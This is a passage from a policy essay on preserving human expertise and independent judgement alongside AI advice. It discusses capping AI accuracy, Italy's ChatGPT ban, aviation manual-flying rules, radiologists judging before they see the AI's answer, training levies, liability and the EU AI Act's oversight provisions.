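American politicians have so far had other aims. Faivre and Cen describe a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies' stock, and one by Senator Mark Kelly to create a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A tax of this kind gives no one a reason to check AI answers, because a data centre uses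 the same electricity whether or not anyone checks them.

Such taxes could still pay for checking. Faivre and Cen note that a tax meant to fund oversight doesn't have to track the harm closely, and that fees from tobacco companies already help fund tobacco regulation in the United States. The money will reliably go to oversight only if the law reserves it for that.

### Making AI advice less accurate

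Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting the accuracy of AI itself, to restore some of the incentive to learn that accurate advice takes away in their model of knowledge collapse. A regulator could do this by garbling the advice with random noise, which acts as a cap on the AI's precision:

1 / capped precision = 1 / AI's own precision + variance of the noise

Noise with a variance of 0.75, for example, turns an AI of precision 4 into one of precision 1.

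If general knowledge can get trapped at zero, the policy may need two phases. The regulator first suspends the AI completely, so that people have to learn for themselves, and waits until general knowledge passes the threshold above which it can sustain itself. The regulator then allows the AI back but permanently caps its precision at the level that is best in the long run. A society still above the threshold can skip the suspension.

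Acemoglu and colleagues proved that no policy that eventually settles on a constant cap does better than this one. But they judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, in which any finite period has no weight. Losses during a suspension would therefore not count, even if it lasted a century.

Suspending AI advice can leave people much worse off at first, as in the earlier example with an effort elasticity of 5. Suppose an AI of precision 4 has already reduced the precision of general knowledge to 0.1. In the first generation of a suspension, people get both their estimates right 17% of the time, compared with 24% if they had kept the AI. Knowledge recovers so slowly that each of the first eleven generations is worse off than it would have been with the AI.

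The regulator also has to know where the threshold is. If it suspends AI for nine generations and then allows a weak one, of precision 0.1, knowledge is still just below the threshold and falls to zero. If it waits one more generation, knowledge recovers, though with these numbers people would do best in the long run if the AI never came back. The threshold depends on how elastic effort is, how well people pool what they learn and how fast knowledge goes out of date, and nobody has measured these for any profession. If Robbins is right that the model should include older experts, the threshold could be wrong even with accurate measurements.

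A cap without a suspension also does harm at first. In the example with an elasticity of 1, a cap that lowers the AI's precision from 4 to 1 would raise long-run welfare from 0.42 to 0.55. But in the first generation under the cap, people would misjudge their own cases 15% of the time instead of 3%, and welfare would drop to 0.36. If the cases are serious illnesses, some patients would die from mistakes that the uncapped AI would have prevented.

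Kallel and El Louadi consider a cap on accuracy politically unrealistic. No company wants to make its own product worse, accuracy has too many dimensions to specify easily, and a country that leads in AI has little interest in limiting it. Inspectors in one country would struggle to verify compliance in another. Users could turn to foreign services or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the added noise. Kallel and El Louadi think limits within single professions are more feasible, since several professions already restrict how their members may give advice.

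An AI company might sometimes hold back answers voluntarily. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, model a company whose AI knows nothing about a new topic until people discuss it on a public forum. In one example with ten rounds, the AI refuses to answer during the first four, so people go to the forum and the AI learns from their discussions. Over all ten rounds, the company's revenue is about 5% higher and users' welfare about 8% higher than if the AI had always answered. But the model has only one AI company. If there were several, a user who got no answer from one could ask another, and the first would lose that user without gaining any data. The model also assumes that the forum stays equally useful however few people visit it, which is unlikely to be true of Stack Overflow today.

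### What happened when AI was switched off

Chinese companies turned off photo recognition in chatbots including Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi during the hours of the 2025 college entrance exam, according to Fortune (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* reported plans to block question-solving again in 2026. Companies can therefore withdraw a function for a few hours when everyone accepts the reason, but withdrawing it until a society has rebuilt its knowledge would be much harder.

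Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is a better test, because people had to work without it. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using the public GitHub activity of 88,022 people. When the Italians lost access, their coding activity fell by 6.4% and their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. When they regained access, they took part in 9.6% more code reviews, discussions and fault reports.

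The developers learned less during the suspension and shared more once the AI was back, which is the opposite of what a suspension is supposed to achieve, at least in the short run. But trying a new language with an AI's help does not mean mastering it, and four weeks is too short for people to rebuild habits of learning or for others to benefit from what they learned. People who expect the AI back next month also have little reason to change how they work.

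*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered only the first few days of the ban, found no clear overall effect on output, though less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. People also got around the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italians searched more for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. People would probably evade a permanent cap too, since so many looked for ways around a ban that lasted only a few weeks.

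### Pooling what people find out

Acemoglu and colleagues' model also supports better pooling of human knowledge, which doesn't require making anyone's advice worse. The table applies both policies to the example with an elasticity of 1, starting after the AI of precision 4 has reduced general knowledge. It excludes the cost of running the policies.

| Policy | Welfare of the first generation | Long-run welfare |
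|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Cap the AI's precision at 1 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Make pooling twice as effective | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The cap achieves more in the long run than doubling the effectiveness of pooling. Pooling would have to become about three times as effective to match it. But better pooling leaves no generation worse off, and it helps even if the regulator is wrong about the elasticity or the threshold.

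The MIT Stone Center gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of good pooling. Kallel and El Louadi add universities and professional standards bodies, and point out that a single country or profession can support these without an international agreement. They also suggest rewarding contributors, for instance with free access to AI in return for data or corrections.

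In the clinic example, telling other clinics about a fault matters as much as finding it. If a report reached only half of them, the planner would order 299 checks instead of 368, and the net gain would fall from 17,665 to about 8,000. Fear of blame often keeps people from reporting failures. Aviation has dealt with this by protecting people who report them. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. ECRI's reporting network for AI errors could do something similar for hospitals, but it is too new to judge by its results.

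Prizes for finding errors also have a precedent, since software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws. Such flaws are usually easy to demonstrate, but it takes an expert to confirm that an AI's diagnosis or legal opinion was wrong, so a prize fund for medicine or law would have to employ some of the experts who are in short supply.

Anyone who pays for contributions also has to avoid paying for copies. A fund that paid for every article or answer would mostly attract AI-written text, which would overwhelm reviewers, as it did on Korean Wikipedia. The fund would do better to pay only for findings that someone else had independently confirmed, though each would cost more.

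Each government may also leave the funding to others. General knowledge crosses borders freely, and Kallel and El Louadi warn that a country can therefore neglect its own institutions and rely on what others discover. Countries would then be in the same position as the ten insurers that each wanted the others to pay for the clinics' checks.

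## Which workplace and professional rules keep independent judgement in practice?

Taxes and subsidies leave workers to decide how to respond. Employers, professional bodies and regulators can more directly set rules for how work is done, such as requiring doctors to read some scans without AI. Airlines have the longest experience with such rules.

### Flying without the autopilot

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to promote manual flying after an analysis of flight data found more handling errors. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, such as during low workload. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) added that pilots should at least occasionally fly a whole departure and arrival by hand, and that the captain should decide when. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific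 evidence supports them. *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this advice, which has no legal force. The binding rules cover training, where pilots must practise manoeuvres such as stall recovery.

Several studies suggest that pilots need practice flying by hand. Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They averaged below the certification standard on all five, although they rated their own skills highly. Most said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

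Pilots who fly by hand to stay sharp may be practising only part of the job. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 Boeing 747 pilots. Eleven at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to keep up their skills, but only two also switched off the flight director, which tells the pilot how to steer. None practised navigating without the flight computer. The pilots could still handle the controls mostly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and noticing failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Following the automation closely may therefore preserve some skill, though 16 pilots are too few to be sure.

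*Flying the Needles* (2016) compared 126 randomly selected airline pilots and found that those on long-haul routes, who make few landings, flew less precisely by hand. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

It is much less clear that the FAA's advice led to more practice. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA did not know whether manual flying had increased. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said its pilots rarely or never encountered.

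European airlines also differ widely in when their pilots fly by hand. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation regulator, describes policies ranging from using full automation except at take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about practice on passenger flights, because flying by hand adds to the crew's workload and can be less precise. Simulators avoid this risk, but they cost money and don't fully reproduce the surprises of a real flight.

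Pilots may also have personal reasons not to practise manual flying. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press article on a survey of about 23 airlines, quotes a comment that pilots fear showing up in flight-data monitoring if they deviate from the normal range. Airlines need this data to see whether pilots practise, but collecting it can discourage them from practising. Airlines might solve this by keeping small deviations during declared practice out of a pilot's record.

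No study seems to have compared pilots' skills before and after the FAA's guidance. The evidence for practice itself is stronger than the evidence for advising airlines to allow it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor can practise her own judgement and still use the AI's help by recording her verdict before she sees the AI's. Her verdict is then independent, and comparing the two can reveal how many errors both of them made.

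Suppose a set of scans contains 100 tumours, though nobody knows the number. The AI finds 90. The doctor, who reads the scans before seeing the AI's results, finds 80, including 72 (80%) of the AI's 90. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she probably found about 80% of all the tumours, which puts the total at 80/0.8 = 100. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

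Now suppose she sees the AI's answer first, accepts all 90 of its findings, and searches the rest less carefully. She finds only four of the ten tumours the AI missed, instead of eight.

| | Doctor judges first | Doctor sees the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours the doctor reports | 80 | 94 |
| Tumours both report | 72 | 90 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 94 |
| Estimated number both missed | 2 | 0 |
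| Actual number both missed | 2 | 6 |

In the second case, the hospital misses more tumours and has no sign that it missed any. Even when the doctor judges first, the estimate will be too low if some tumours are hard for both her and the AI to see.

Experiments suggest that people defer to AI less when they make their own judgement first, even when the AI is right. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs which made people think before accepting AI advice, including one that asked for their own decision first, reduced overreliance, though people liked the most effective designs least. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 19 veterinary radiologists, those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. An organisation can reduce this reluctance to accept the AI's advice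 by having someone else settle disagreements.

A doctor who knows the AI's answer is coming may also give a hasty first verdict. The hospital can check for this by withholding the AI's answer altogether in some cases. It has to choose these cases at random, because doctors might pick the easy ones.

Suppose a department reads 8,000 scans a year and withholds the AI's answer from its doctors on 400 of them (5%). If the doctors get 10% of these wrong, the department can estimate their unaided error rate to within about three percentage points. If the AI would have cut the error rate to 7%, withholding its answer leads to about 12 extra errors a year. The department could avoid many of them by having a colleague compare the doctor's verdict with the AI's before the patient hears the result.

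Both methods take time, and people may stop thinking if the system interrupts them too often. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes letting routine work proceed and requiring a written justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. But a random sample should still include cases where the AI is confident, or nobody will find its mistakes in those cases.

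### How much human reading can AI replace?

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. This works best if the second reader doesn't see the first one's verdict.

The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether AI could replace some of this reading. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this method cut the radiologists' reading by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

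Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always better. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are found between two screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The trial tested whether screening with AI was no worse than screening without it, and the AI method passed. The difference of 11 women could be due to chance. Epocrates reports that 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups.

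These results make it hard to defend double reading of every mammogram just to preserve independence. But most women in the AI group had only one human reader, who could also see the AI's assessment. The trial also relied on radiologists who had trained before the AI was introduced, so it can't show how well the method will work after years of reduced practice.

Less reading can also mean fewer readers. England's breast-screening programme expects each reader to read at least 5,000 cases a year. If two people read each mammogram, a programme screening 100,000 women a year needs 200,000 readings, enough for 40 readers to meet that minimum. Cutting the readings by 44% leaves 112,000, enough for 22.

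The programme could keep an independent check with little extra work. The 112,000 readings consist of 12,000 mammograms read by two people and 88,000 read by one. If a second radiologist who hadn't seen the AI's score or the first verdict read a random 5% of those 88,000, that would add 4,400 readings, and the programme would still save about 42% of the original work. Evidence would build up slowly, though, since at the trial's overall rate only about seven of those 4,400 women would have an interval cancer. Small programmes would have to pool their results.

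### Examinations without AI

A professional body can require members to prove from time to time that they can still work without AI. This would reveal lost skill before an emergency does and give members a reason to practise. It would also help newcomers show employers a skill that an AI-written application no longer demonstrates.

In aviation, such a test can fail to measure a pilot's own skill. American rules let pilots use varying levels of automation in many tests, and an examiner told the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General that most pilots turn on the autopilot "as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes. In its guidance, the FAA also warns that familiar, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's true skill, and recommends adding unexpected situations.

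Recertification doesn't necessarily improve results either. Gray and colleagues (2014, *JAMA*) compared American internists who had to recertify with others who had qualified slightly earlier and were exempt. They found no difference in the growth of hospital admissions that good outpatient care can prevent, though costs grew slightly less for patients of the doctors who had to recertify. The requirement was not designed to counter reliance on AI, so a test designed for that purpose might do better.

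Such a test could have one part without AI and another with an AI whose answers include planted errors, to detect both lost skill and misplaced trust. Testing only unaided work could exclude people who are slow at a task but good at judging whether it was done well. The main drawbacks are the time experts spend preparing and taking the test, and the loss of useful professionals if the pass mark is too high.

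### Who pays for practice that earns nothing?

None of these rules helps if firms stop hiring beginners. Brookings describes the loss of junior posts as a coordination failure that industry associations, credentialing bodies and governments have to address, because no firm can solve it alone. One way is a training levy, which every firm pays and which returns money to firms that train people. Firms that only poach trained staff then still help pay for training.

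Since April 2017, Britain has charged large employers an apprenticeship levy of 0.5% of their pay bill, above an allowance. In England, apprenticeship starts fell from about 495,000 in 2016/17 to 376,000 in 2017/18. Other apprenticeship rules changed around the same time, so the levy may not have caused the whole fall. But many employers spent the money on advanced courses for existing staff, which did not train beginners. A levy meant to produce future experts should therefore pay only for training newcomers.

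A subsidy for junior posts is more direct. In the earlier example of three law firms, training a junior cost each firm 300, and the firm that drafted standard contracts could recover only 255. A subsidy of slightly more than 45 would persuade it to train one. If the other two firms also claimed the subsidy for juniors they would have trained anyway, the government would pay about 135 for one extra lawyer. A loan to the junior could achieve the same at less public cost, if she later earned enough to repay it.

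American hospitals have long received such subsidies. Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, pays them more than $15 billion a year towards training doctors. Since 1997, Congress has largely capped the number of posts Medicare supports at each hospital. One weakness of this approach, as the cap shows, is that a government has to guess how many experts a profession will need.

A junior whose job is subsidised may still spend her days forwarding AI drafts. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the software that assigns work should track what juniors can do and give them tasks slightly beyond it, with AI help that is gradually withdrawn. The software would also give experienced staff some tasks that AI could have done, to maintain their skills. Work would be slower or worse in the short run, and nobody has yet tested whether the learning is worth it.

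Tsim and colleagues propose a scheme for medical training that sorts tasks according to the trainee's knowledge and the AI's. The AI may support a trainee who can judge its answer, but a human expert should teach tasks that depend on ethical or physical judgement, and tasks where letting AI do the work would harm the trainee's development too much. The scheme's weakness is that it relies on trainees knowing their own limits, and they cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. A supervisor would probably have to do much of the sorting.

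### When does liability buy only a signature?

Liability helps when a check is worth making but mostly protects people outside the firm. The earlier programmer's AI gets 1% of updates wrong. A check costs 4 and catches 60% of faults. Each fault that gets through costs the programmer and her employer a total of 500, and outsiders another 500. Suppose also that it costs 0.1 to sign a statement that someone has checked the update. The table shows the combined expected cost per update to the programmer and her employer.

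| When the firm must compensate outsiders | No check, no signature | Signature only | Check and signature | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 | Do nothing |
| Unless someone signed | 10.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 | Sign without checking |
| Unless it can prove that someone checked | 10.0 | 10.1 | 6.1 | Check |
| Always | 10.0 | 10.1 | 8.1 | Check |

When courts or clients accept a checker's signature as proof of care, a firm will pay only for the signature. A judgement that the checker records before seeing the AI's answer would be much better evidence, as would a record of how many deliberately planted errors the checker catches.

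No liability rule gives the programmer the skill to check. If she catches less than 40% of the faults, a firm that always pays for the harm does better by not checking. A firm that can avoid liability by proving it checked would keep paying for checks even if they caught nothing, because each check would cost 4 and save it 5 in compensation.

It also matters who pays for mistakes. If the law holds the signer responsible but her employer gives her a minute for an hour's work, she bears a risk she can't reduce. Tomašev and colleagues warn against this arrangement, in which a person with no real control over the outcome is there to absorb the blame. They call it a "moral crumple zone". The law can avoid it by making the firm pay, since the firm decides how much time she gets.

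American lawyers must sign their court filings and make reasonable inquiries first. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has since recorded more than a thousand court cases worldwide involving AI-invented material. The threat of a penalty doesn't make everyone check, even though looking up a citation takes minutes. But lawyers' use of AI has also grown, and nobody knows how many more false citations there would have been without penalties.

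Liability can discourage independent judgement. A doctor who overrules the AI and is wrong may look more careless than one who follows it and is equally wrong. A firm that records its AI's faults creates evidence that injured people can use against it, which gives the firm a reason not to look for faults or report them.

### Does EU law require competence or only presence?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Developers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

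The law therefore requires more than someone's presence. But it doesn't specify how overseers should prove their competence, or require them to practise without AI or record a verdict before the AI does. A hospital could probably comply by appointing a qualified radiologist who hadn't read a scan without AI for years.

The Act comes closest to requiring a second reading when AI identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. But both people judge the match the AI proposed, so the same resemblance may mislead them both.

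Article 4 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025. As originally adopted, it requires organisations that provide or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff have enough "AI literacy", meaning knowledge of how AI works and what can go wrong with it. A doctor can know that AI sometimes misses tumours and still be unable to find the ones it missed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed weakening the duty by having governments encourage AI literacy instead of requiring organisations to ensure it.

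The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone in December 2026, and there is no evidence of how well it works.

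### Which rule suits which failure?

| Failure | Most suitable rules | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that nobody shares | Publishing results from withheld cases and blind second readings | Little so far | Published faults can lead to lawsuits |
| Weak checking | Judging first; liability for the firm | Experiments show less deference to AI, including when it is right | Extra time, and signatures in place of checks |
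| Decayed skill | Unaided practice and tests | Recent practice predicts pilots' skill, but the effect of the guidance is unknown | Slower or less accurate work during practice |
| Missing successors | Levies and subsidies for training newcomers; tasks chosen for learning | Mixed for levies, and none yet for AI-assigned tasks | Paying for training that firms would have provided anyway |

An organisation that doesn't know which of these problems it has could start by withholding the AI's answer in a small random sample of cases. If experienced staff do as well on those cases as they did in earlier years, the organisation can put off compulsory practice. If newcomers do much worse than earlier newcomers with the same experience, it should change their training, even if its results with AI are still improving.
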